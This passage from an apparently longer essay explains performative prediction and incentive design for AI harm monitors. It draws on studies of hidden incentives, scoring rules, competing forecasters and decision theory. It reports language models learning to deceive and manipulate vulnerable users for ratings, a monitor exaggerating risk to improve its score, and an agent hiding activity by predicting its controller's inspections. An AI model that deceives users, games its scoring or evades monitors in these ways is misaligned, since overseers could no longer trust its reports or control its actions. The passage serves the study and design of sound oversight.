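Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested how the choice of training method affects whether a learner steers outcomes to improve its score. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner could gain from some behaviour but wouldn't learn it, however much training it had. They worried that a developer could expose a hidden incentive by changing the training method, even if the scoring rule stayed the same.

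In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. So the learner can make the next prediction easier by adding about 0.25 to its squared error now. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this.

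Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Learners often failed the test when the population was large. The individual learners still weren't trained to look ahead, but those that happened to make their own future easier got better scores and were copied.

In a second test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers wanted the program to consider only the immediate reward, and so defect. Population-based training again often made it cooperate. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation in 3 of 5 runs, even though it involved no copying between learners. A program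 that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when the reward is higher, so it can wrongly attribute the higher reward to its current move instead of its previous one.

They also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what users liked and which users came back. Population-based training improved its predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. In the long run, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user. They built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, and this happened even without population-based training, so the experiment shows only that a different training method can increase the effect.

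Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's steering would benefit whichever learner came next. This worked well in both simple tests, except in some cases with small populations, but not in the news simulation. Two monitors that took turns on the same agents might have the same difficulty if the effects of one monitor's forecasts lasted until its next turn.

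The evidence from language models is less direct. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a check on a few typical users would probably miss the problem. But the models were rewarded for approval rather than accuracy, and influencing a user in conversation may be easier to learn than influencing an event by publishing a probability.

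A direct test could ask a language model to forecast events whose probability is 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is the model's own forecast. The only honest forecast is 0.5, because no other forecast equals the probability it produces. If the score is negative squared error, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 both have an expected score of −0.05. Researchers could train one copy of the model on past outcomes and another by reinforcement learning on events that its forecasts affect, then see whether either copy's forecasts moved to 0 or 1. After training, they could also tell the first copy that its forecasts now affect the events, to test how it generalises.

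### Hiding some of the forecasts

Stuart Armstrong proposed training an oracle only on forecasts that nobody sees. In Hudson and Treutlein's description, developers hide a small, random share of the forecasts until the outcome is known, and update the oracle only on those. The oracle then learns to answer as if nobody will read its forecast, even though people usually do. For a monitor, this is close to training only on the randomly chosen runs that an operator leaves alone, as described earlier.

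Hudson and Treutlein point out that this proposal can fail if people who need an answer and can't see one forecast ask the same question again in different words. When they act on the answer they can see, the oracle influences the outcome used to train it on the hidden forecast. Two oracles can also undermine each other. If two AI companies each ask their own oracle about future semiconductor prices, each oracle may ignore its own influence but account for the effect of the other's published forecast. Both can then settle only on self-consistent forecasts, so the original problem returns. Two monitors watching the same agent would have a similar problem if one could still pause the agent while the other's forecast was hidden.

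### Outsiders who move the forecast

Someone who wants to steer an outcome can make use of even an honest forecaster, because changing the forecast can change what people do in response. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes how an organisation called Delphi Analytica published a poll in 2017 that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. Nobody could establish that the poll was real. On the betting site PredictIt, a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the people behind the poll wanted attention and perhaps a betting profit, although Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market. The poll may also have affected the race, since Kid Rock shared it and later said he would take a "hard look"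 at running.

The essay also describes an attempt to manipulate forecasters' combined judgment directly. ReplicationMarkets, a project that forecast whether scientific results would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, found that about a third of the surveys in one round came from a coordinated attack. Its organisers said that the attack would have changed some forecasts and prizes, but by less than they had feared.

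The comparison with AI monitors is an inference, but the incentives are clear. A competitor might want a monitor to pause a company's agent, while someone using the agent to steal data would want to prevent that. If the monitor paused the agent at a fixed threshold, either could succeed by slightly moving a forecast that was already close to it. In the contract market described earlier, a competitor could stop the agent by buying one contract, at an expected cost of 25 cents.

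Suppose instead that six evaluators forecast harm, and the monitor pauses the agent if their average is above 30 percent. If five of them honestly report 35 percent, the sixth can prevent the pause by reporting zero, which brings the average down to about 29 percent. If the five report 28 percent, the sixth can trigger a pause by reporting anything above 40. Using the median would stop a single evaluator from doing either, but not three working together. It also wouldn't help if someone had planted false evidence that all six relied on.

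Operators are more likely to discover a manipulation that prevents a pause than one that causes a false alarm, because harm may follow and reveal that the forecast was too low, whereas after a pause nobody sees whether the run would have caused harm. Operators could check for false alarms by letting some flagged runs continue, but an outsider who knows which ones could make them cause harm so that the false alarm looks justified.

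## Forecasting the result of each possible action

When people ask a forecaster what will happen, the right answer depends on what they do after hearing it. They could instead ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability of the outcome for each action they could take.

### An epidemic that nobody can forecast

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the difference with a simplified epidemic. A forecaster announces the probability that there will be many Covid-19 cases, and the government orders social distancing if that probability is above one half. Cases stay low if there is distancing and are high otherwise, so a forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. No forecast comes true, for the same reason as with the threshold monitor.

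A conditional forecast solves this by predicting the outcome of each possible action. Suppose the forecaster reports that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, and the government orders distancing. Both forecasts are correct, and they would still be correct if the government had decided otherwise, because the forecaster's report influences which action the government takes but not what follows from each action. For the threshold monitor, the conditional forecast is a 60 percent risk of harm if the agent runs and a 5 percent risk if the monitor pauses it, wherever the operator sets the threshold.

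Conditional forecasts can also make repeated correction unnecessary. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of training is enough if the action alone determines the outcome's probability and every action always has some chance of being taken. The theorem ignores sampling error and assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities. The harm rate among agents that run is 60 percent whatever the monitor forecast last month, so retraining does not make the forecasts swing back and forth.

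### When the action does not carry the whole effect

All this relies on a condition that Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance, which means that once the action is fixed, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action, and that no hidden factor influence both the action and the outcome. They prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, there may be no correct conditional forecast.

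This can happen in the epidemic example if the public also reads the forecast. Suppose the government doesn't order distancing. If the forecast probability that cases will soar is above one half, people stay at home and cases remain low. If it is lower, people go out and cases soar, so no forecast for "no order" comes true. The forecaster could give a separate forecast for each combination of government order and public behaviour, but the government can't choose what the public does.

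A hidden common cause creates a different problem. For example, an operator might see a warning light that the forecaster can't. The light comes on in half of an agent's runs, and in those runs the risk of harm is 60 percent if the agent continues and 10 percent if the operator pauses it. The other runs are harmless. After a reassuring forecast, the operator pauses only the runs with the light on, so harm follows 10 percent of pauses. After an alarming forecast, the operator pauses every run, and harm follows only 5 percent. The correct forecast for a pause therefore depends on the forecast itself. Worse, after a reassuring forecast none of the runs that continue cause harm, so a forecast of zero risk for continuing would come true. If the operator took that forecast as a reason never to pause, 30 percent of runs would cause harm.

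The list of actions can also be too coarse. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order there. The forecaster could still influence the meal. For instance, predicting that he won't enjoy it might lead him to order something cheap. "Let the agent continue" is also too coarse if it covers both close supervision and no supervision. Boeken and colleagues accept that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

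### What central banks assume about their own future policy

When central banks forecast, they have to decide which of their own actions to assume. Inflation two years from now depends on interest rates over the whole period, but at each meeting the bank sets only the current rate. Woodford compares three ways of choosing the later rates to assume in the forecast.

Until August 2004, the Bank of England projected inflation by assuming that its interest rate would stay constant. Its committee could try different constant rates until projected inflation was on target eight quarters ahead, and it didn't have to reveal its plans. But a projection could itself be a reason to doubt that the rate would stay constant. In February 2004, the Bank projected that with a constant rate of 4 percent, inflation would reach the 2 percent target after eight quarters and then keep rising. If nothing unexpected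 happened, the same exercise a year later would show inflation going above target, giving the committee a reason to raise the rate. The Bank did raise it later in 2004.

The February projection may have been a good forecast of what would happen if the interest rate stayed at 4 percent, but the Bank used it to justify a decision when it had no reason to expect the rate to stay there. An interest rate that never responds to inflation also often leads to the indeterminacy described earlier. In models where people extrapolate from the past, it often makes inflation explode.

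The Bank then switched to the interest rates that financial markets expected. On that assumption, its February 2004 projection would have shown inflation reaching about 2 percent only after three years. The switch avoids assuming a constant rate when everyone expects a change, but the assumed path still doesn't respond to inflation. The committee also has only one path to consider, so if that path misses the target, the projection doesn't show what to do instead. And if the committee doesn't expect to follow the path, the public has little reason to rely on the projection.

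By 2007, the central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden were publishing projections based on the interest rates they expected to set. Woodford (2007), in *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, prefers this approach because a projection can be consistent only if it models what the bank itself will do. But he doesn't think a committee should simply pick its favourite path at every meeting. A bank could keep policy loose today while projecting lower inflation in two years, then do the same at the next meeting. The reduction would always be two years away, so people would have no reason to expect it.

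Even a bank with stable goals and a correct model can have this problem, because a bank that decides afresh every time has no reason to keep its promises. After a temporary rise in firms' costs, its best plan is to keep policy tight for a while after the shock has passed, but when that time comes it drops the plan. If the public foresees this, the result is worse than if the bank had never counted on the plan, because counting on it led the bank to raise its interest rate too little at the start.

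Woodford's remedy is to apply the same condition to every future date in the projection. Norway's central bank came close to this by requiring its projected inflation gap (inflation minus the target) and output gap to have opposite signs and shrink to zero in proportion. As a formula, the condition is

inflation gap + φ × output gap = 0,

where φ is a positive number. If φ is 0.5, the bank can accept inflation 1 point above target in a quarter when it projects output 2 percent below normal. As long as nothing unexpected happens, the path that meets this condition today will also meet it at the next meeting, so the bank has no reason to abandon it.

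Woodford's argument also applies, by inference, to a monitor that watches an agent over many steps. The risk of letting the agent take its next step depends on what the monitor will do afterwards. Suppose each step carries a 1 percent risk of harm, and the monitor always assumes that it will pause the agent after one more step. Each time, it forecasts a 1 percent risk and lets the agent continue, so the pause is always postponed, like the disinflation that is always two years away. After 50 steps, the chance that the agent has caused harm is about 39 percent.

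### Forecasts that nobody can check

Conditional forecasts create a new scoring problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be compared with what happened. Othman and Sandholm used an example in 2010 to show how a forecaster can exploit this. In the version that Boeken and colleagues use, a decision maker chooses between action A, which succeeds half the time, and action B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast of success and pays the forecaster according to the Brier score.

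| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action chosen | True chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.19 |

The forecaster does better by lying about A, because B's result is easier to predict. The lie halves the chance of success, but the forecaster's record looks perfect because the forecast for B was right and nobody tested the one for A.

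Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Hudson points out that such rules are attractive in AI safety because developers can use them without saying how good or bad every outcome would be.

A harm monitor could improve its score by exaggerating the risk of the safer action, and the lie could cause harm. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a database, with a 30 percent risk of harm if it continues and a 95 percent risk if it stops. The operator chooses the action with the lower forecast of harm. An honest monitor would let the agent continue and score −0.21 on average, where scores closer to zero are better. A monitor that put the risk of continuing at 99 percent would make the operator stop the agent, and would score about −0.05. Its record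 would show an accurate forecast of 95 percent for stopping.

Prediction markets have a related weakness. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who uses prediction markets to decide which of two software developers to hire. The market forecasts give developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70 and 80 percent. The markets pay only for improving a forecast, and the manager cancels the market for the developer who isn't hired. The expert can therefore earn money only if the manager hires A, and can make that happen by pushing B's forecast below 70 percent.

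### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues repair the incentive by giving every action some chance of being taken and dividing the forecaster's score by that chance. If the decision maker takes action a with probability d, the forecast for a counts towards the expected payment as

d × (score for a)/d = score for a.

The probability cancels out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing it. In the example with actions A and B, honest forecasts have a total expected score of −0.25 − 0.1875, or about −0.44. Reporting 20 percent for A lowers the total to about −0.53, whichever action the lie makes more likely.

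Chen and colleagues also prove that a market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. Otherwise, an expert could, without losing money, report anything about an action that will never be taken.

The payments can become very large. If the decision maker takes an action once in 1,000 decisions, the score for that action's forecast is multiplied by 1,000 when the action is taken. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst possible loss has no limit if the probability of an action can get arbitrarily close to zero.

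A bigger problem is that a safety monitor sometimes has to take the dangerous action. If an operator left 1 percent of dangerous agents running, and each had a 60 percent risk of causing harm, then about 10 of every 1,000 would run and about 6 would cause harm. Leaving only 0.01 percent running would make harm rare, but there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 ran, in which case their forecasts would go unchecked. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and that smaller probabilities require more training data.

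The random checks described earlier, in which an operator lets some flagged runs continue, could serve the same purpose. But they would give the monitor an incentive to be honest only if its developers also adjusted its score for the probability of each check.

### What ordinary scores cannot do

A decision maker who takes each action some of the time must also adjust the scores. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general impossibility theorem, which applies even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It covers ordinary scoring rules under which a slightly wrong forecast of an outcome that is easy to predict can score better than a correct forecast of one that is hard to predict. For any such rule, some way of choosing actions rewards a wrong forecast, even for the action taken.

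The example keeps the success rates of 50 percent for A and 25 percent for B but uses an odd decision rule. The decision maker chooses B only if the forecast for A is at most 40 percent and the forecast for B is at least 40 percent. With honest forecasts, the decision maker chooses A and the expected score is −0.25. Reporting 40 percent for both leads the decision maker to choose B and raises the expected score to −0.21, even though the forecast for B is 15 percentage points too high. If the decision maker instead chooses at random a third of the time, the false forecasts still score higher, at about −0.22 compared with −0.24 for honest ones.

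Few people would follow such a rule, and the theorem doesn't prove that every real decision maker would reward a false forecast for the chosen action. In the earlier example, the decision maker took the action with the higher forecast, and the best-scoring forecaster was still accurate about that action. But a designer can't rely on an ordinary scoring rule without knowing how people will use the forecasts.

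One of Boeken and colleagues' two solutions is for a decision maker who always takes the action with the best expected result. The forecaster's reward is the value of the actual result plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, success is worth 1 and failure 0, so choosing A instead of B is worth 0.25 on average. The bonus might be 0.2 × (1 − squared error), which is at most 0.2 and so can't make up for the 0.25 lost by choosing B. Honest forecasts then earn 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average, while steering the decision maker to B earns at most about 0.41. Any forecast for A above the one for B would lead to the same choice, but the bonus gives the forecaster a reason to report exactly 50 percent.

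This method requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome and to know the smallest difference in expected value between any two actions. If that difference could be as small as 0.01, the bonus has to be just as small, and a forecast that was wrong by 10 percentage points would reduce the forecaster's reward by only 0.0001. It also brings back the difficulty of specifying human values. A decision maker who needs only a good choice could ask for a recommendation instead of probabilities. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision maker can give one expert an incentive to recommend the action the decision maker would most prefer.

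The other solution removes the reward for predictable outcomes. Boeken and colleagues leave out the part of the Brier penalty that comes from the outcome's own uncertainty. They score only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, which they estimate from repeated outcomes. If an action has been taken n times under the same forecast f, and the event happened in a share h of those cases, the estimate is

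(h − f)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

Suppose a monitor forecasts harm in 20 percent of runs, and 3 of 10 runs cause harm. The estimated squared gap between the forecast and the true risk is 0.01 − 0.023, or about −0.013. The true squared gap can't be negative, but the estimate is right on average with two or more runs. A correct forecast has an expected penalty of zero whether the risk is 5 percent or 50 percent, so making outcomes more predictable no longer lowers that penalty.

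This method doesn't penalise a false forecast for an action that isn't taken, either. Suppose the decision maker always takes the action with the better forecast, and a forecaster reports a false 20 percent for A and an accurate 25 percent for B. The decision maker takes B and never tests the forecast for A, so the forecaster's expected penalty is zero, the same as an honest forecaster's. To penalise the lie, the decision maker would again have to take every action sometimes. The method also needs several comparable outcomes under the same forecast, which are hard to get when the harm is rare or severe.

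### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters. Each forecasts the outcome of every action, and after the decision each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. These rewards add up to zero, so if all the forecasters are equally accurate, none of them gains when the decision maker picks an action that is easier to predict.

The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. In the earlier example, A and B have true success rates of 50 and 25 percent. If both forecasters report 20 percent for A, the decision maker chooses B and both get zero. But either forecaster could report 50 percent for A, so that the decision maker chooses A, and gain 0.09 at its rival's expense. If both report 90 percent for B, either could report the true 25 percent without changing the decision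 and gain about 0.42. So neither pair of lies is a Nash equilibrium.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. This overcomes Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result without using random choices. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike can do this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

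The theorem guarantees honesty only about the action taken. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but they can be somewhat wrong about them without penalty. A decision maker who wants accurate forecasts for more actions can choose at random among those that seem acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires taking an action that would be unacceptable if its true risk were known.

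Competition could also make very detailed lists of actions practical. Hudson shows that a decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half contains the better choice, without distorting the incentives. With 1,000 actions, this takes about 10 comparisons. If another forecaster first predicts which action will be chosen, one comparison of that action with all the rest is enough.

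Believing the most favourable forecast could be dangerous when forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one monitor puts the risk of letting an agent run at 60 percent, another misses the danger and reports 2 percent, and both put the risk after a pause at 5 percent. The rule would let the agent run, because 2 percent is lower than 5 percent. Averaging the forecasts gives 31 percent for running, so the decision maker would pause the agent. Hudson proves that averaging also works for two forecasters, given a standard assumption about the decision maker's preferences. With three or more, one honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh the others, so the guarantee holds only if groups of forecasters can change their reports together or the decision maker sometimes leaves one forecaster out at random.

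Hudson's theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster who knows more than its rival can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of success, and B's chance is either 10 or 40 percent, with equal probability. One forecaster knows which, while its rival knows only the average and reports 25 percent. When the true figure is 40 percent and the better-informed forecaster reports it honestly, the decision maker chooses A and both forecasters score zero. If it reports 51 percent instead, the decision maker chooses B. The better-informed forecaster then gains about 0.01, because it is off by 11 points and its rival by 15, but the decision maker gets a 40 percent chance of success instead of 50.

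A clever rival could prevent this. If B is chosen only when its true chance is 40 percent, the rival should report 40 percent, which removes the benefit of exaggerating. But the rival would have to work out what the other forecaster's behaviour reveals, and Hudson's theorems don't cover that.

If two copies of the same model always gave the same answer, they would always score zero, whether or not they were honest. Hudson avoids this in training by treating the rival's forecast as fixed when updating a model, so a change toward honesty still earns a reward. After training, a model that knew its rival was an identical copy might reason differently, since any change to its own forecast would also appear in the copy's.

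Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with better predicted results. Hudson deliberately let training account for how forecasts changed the decision, which rewarded the model for steering it. Without competition, the model became the most accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy improved both for the actions taken and across all actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

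In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training a model against an identical copy of itself reduced steering about as well as removing the reward for it. Training it on two slightly different forecasts, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suggests this may be because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions.

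The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters. But the main experiments didn't test the theorem's claim that competition works even when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, because the decision maker in them gave every action some chance of being chosen. The simulation also didn't include forecasters with separate sources of information, as monitors from two companies would have.

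## Systems that forecast their own choices

A conditional forecast leaves the choice of action to somebody else. A system that both forecasts and acts, such as a language model that writes down how risky its next command is, makes that choice itself. To predict the outcome, it has to predict its own choice, which in turn depends on the prediction. Decision theorists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

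### Death in Damascus

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, repeats a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that the appointment had always been in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book names the city he is in.

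Suppose the predictions are right 90 percent of the time whichever city he chooses, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. Let p now be the probability the man gives to his own going to Aleppo. He then believes that the book says Aleppo with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. He can't change the book, so he works out his chance of survival in each city as

Aleppo: 0.9 − 0.8p

Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8p.

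If he is 80 percent sure that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.26 and Damascus 0.74, so he should stay. But once he is 80 percent sure that he will stay, the values swap, so he should go. The values are equal only when he thinks he is equally likely to go or stay.

Causal decision theory compares acts in this way, by what each would bring about when whatever the act can't influence is held fixed. Evidential decision theory compares them by what one should expect on learning that one has performed each act. By that standard, the man has a 10 percent chance of surviving in either city, so even a small travel cost makes staying in Damascus the better choice. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) works through a version with a travel cost and concludes that he should wait in Damascus. On the causal theory, a travel cost of 0.08 only moves the balance point from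 50 to 45 percent.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) also says the man should obviously stay in Damascus. It objects that a causal reasoner who keeps changing his mind assumes Death can predict everything he does except the final change. More deliberation doesn't remove the disagreement between the causal and evidential theories either. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) finds that an argument to the contrary needs questionable extra assumptions in this case.

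The calculation also gives two numbers that a controller could easily confuse. At p = 0.5, the man values each city at 0.5, but he expects to survive only 10 percent of the time because Death usually predicts him correctly. He uses the first number to choose between the cities and the second to forecast the outcome. A controller that reported the first number to its operator as its chance of success would badly overstate that chance.

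### Deliberation that ends in a tie

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which each judgement about the acts changes the probabilities behind the next judgement. In a simple version of such a model, the man adds g times the difference between the two values to p:

new p = p + g × (value of Aleppo − value of Damascus).

Each step then multiplies the gap between p and 0.5 by 1 − 1.6g. If g is 1 and p starts at 0.8, p moves to 0.32, then 0.61, then 0.44, and approaches 0.5. If g is 1.5, the swings grow until p jumps between 0 and 1. As with the retrained monitors, smaller steps prevent the overshooting, and Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always converges in this problem.

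The resting point is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief in which the man's assessment of his options gives him no reason to change his mind. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Richard Jeffrey with an earlier equilibrium idea, ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who has decided on it. Neither going to Aleppo nor staying in Damascus is ratifiable.

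In equilibrium, the man knows what to believe but not where to go, and he must either travel to Aleppo or not. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person is always in equilibrium, and that acting from a 50–50 state of belief amounts to performing a mixture of the two acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that this proposal miscalculates expected utilities in many such cases, and tentatively prefers James Joyce's version. Joyce requires people to use all the relevant evidence freely available to them before they act. Deliberation keeps supplying such evidence until they reach equilibrium, and then they may pick either act.

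Armendt thinks this is too demanding. Deliberation takes time, and a person who has to stop early can rationally do whatever looks best at that moment. Someone who sees where the deliberation is heading can skip the rest and "just pick". All three accounts permit either city at equilibrium, so the choice of city must depend on something other than the comparison of values. The blog post *Dicing with death* draws that conclusion explicitly. In another post, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests treating a "state of indecision" as only having certain probabilities for one's acts, with no special mechanism that turns it into an act. He says he is "not sure" what the man should do.

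How a machine breaks the tie can decide whether it succeeds. Suppose a controller can inspect one of two servers each night, and an agent with a copy of the controller's program hides its activity on the server it expects the controller to skip. The more the controller expects to inspect server A, the better server B looks. If the agent predicts the choice correctly 90 percent of the time, the controller catches it on 10 percent of nights. If the controller chose with a random-number generator that the agent can't see or reproduce, it would catch the agent on half of them. Stopping the deliberation at a deadline wouldn't help. With the numbers above, the controller favours B at the first step, A at the second and B at the third, so the agent can predict the choice by counting the steps.

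### Levi's objection

The argument so far assumes that the man can assign a probability to going to Aleppo while he is still deciding whether to go. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied this, saying that "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists Wolfgang Spohn on Levi's side, and Joyce and Alan Hájek on the other. If Levi is right, Skyrms's process can't start, because it has no p to adjust.

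One argument for the thesis starts from a common way to measure someone's probability for an event, which is to find the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose somebody offers a controller a bet that pays $10 if it pauses an agent. The controller can guarantee a win by pausing the agent, so the odds it accepts show what it is willing to do for $10, not what it expected to do beforehand.

Critics can reply that this undermines one way of measuring the belief but not the belief itself. They can add that a forecast of one's own decision may be justified because it is self-fulfilling. For example, someone who firmly expects to catch the early train packs the night before, and so catches it. How much of the disagreement is substantive depends on what "probability" means. Levi has a strong case if it means a disposition to bet, but a looser meaning allows forecasts of one's own acts. Hájek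 thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream decision theory and has absurd consequences. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies that he has overlooked the best version of the thesis.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi replies to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had split the thesis into a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, people assign no probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Under the weak version, they merely don't assign those options probabilities of zero or one. Levi defends the general idea but rejects this wording of the weak version as false.

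Despite such arguments, a programmer can store a probability for a controller's next act, and an outside evaluator can forecast that act. The practical risk is in how the controller uses the probability. If it has paused an agent in 95 percent of past runs and treats that record as a reason to pause again, it has replaced the decision with a forecast. Assigning an act zero probability causes a separate problem, even for a system that aims only to take the larger of two sums of money.

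### Why an agent might take $5 instead of $10

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To work out what it would get by taking the $5, it might divide the probability that it takes the $5 and gets a given sum by the probability that it takes the $5. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

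Replacing probabilities with logical proof makes the problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. In reality, the agent gets the amount it takes. One statement of this form is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

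1. Suppose a proof of this statement exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
4. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can work this out from its own program.
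5. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent makes this mistake whenever it searches for long enough, so more thinking time doesn't prevent it. Experience doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent never takes the $10, so it never learns what it would have received. Demski and Garrabrant call the kind of statement that misleads the agent a spurious counterfactual. The statement is logically true, but the agent treats it as describing what taking the $10 would cause.

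Giving every act a small probability avoids dividing by zero but can produce a similar mistake. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that would perform a certain act only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. When it imagines performing the act, it also imagines that its hardware is damaged. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 expects to take the $5, thinks that only damage could make it take the $10, and knows that repairs cost $8. The $10 then looks worth $2, and the agent takes the $5.

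Random experiments can break the link between the act and the damage. If the agent takes the $10 at random in 1 percent of cases, and because of damage in only 0.01 percent, it values the $10 at about $9.92. But when the untried act is to let a dangerous AI agent run, experiments have the same drawback as the random checks described earlier.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't settle itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that can answer questions about programs that also consult it. A program can query the oracle on whether another program, or itself, outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

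A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always returns yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always returns no, the program always outputs 1, so either fixed answer is wrong. If the oracle returns yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

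Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such questions at once. They use a more general fixed-point theorem than the 1954 proofs did. Where the answer jumps from one value to another, this theorem allows it to take any value in between. Consistency alone then determines the odds, as it would determine the 54.5 percent chance of a pause for the threshold monitor.

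An agent can use the oracle to choose. Measure the value of each of two acts from 0 to 1, and write a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (value of act 1 − value of act 0).

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and performs act 1 if so. If the acts are equally good, the oracle's random answer breaks the tie, a step missing from deliberational equilibrium.

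The same device applies to Death in Damascus. Suppose Death asks the oracle whether the man's chance of going to Aleppo is above one half, and the man asks which city is safer. The only consistent solution is for each of them to choose a city at random with equal odds. The oracle makes a fresh random choice for every question, so Death can't see the man's answer and finds him only half the time. Nobody's forecast is wrong, but Death is no longer a reliable predictor.

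The oracle ensures that a self-consistent forecast exists, but there may be more than one. If a program outputs 1 whenever the oracle answers that it probably will, the oracle can consistently answer always yes, always no, or yes half the time at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents using a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. Suppose two agents can communicate only if they choose the same one of two channels. One oracle makes both choose the first, another makes both choose the second, and a third makes them choose at random and fail to communicate half the time. The choice of oracle therefore determines how the agents play, much as a rule for choosing among the founder's self-consistent forecasts could decide her company's future.

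Some reflective oracles are "limit computable", which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but it may never be able to tell that they have settled. Both *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) rely on this property. Limit computability is enough for a mathematical theory of self-prediction, but not for a controller that must decide by a deadline.

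### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

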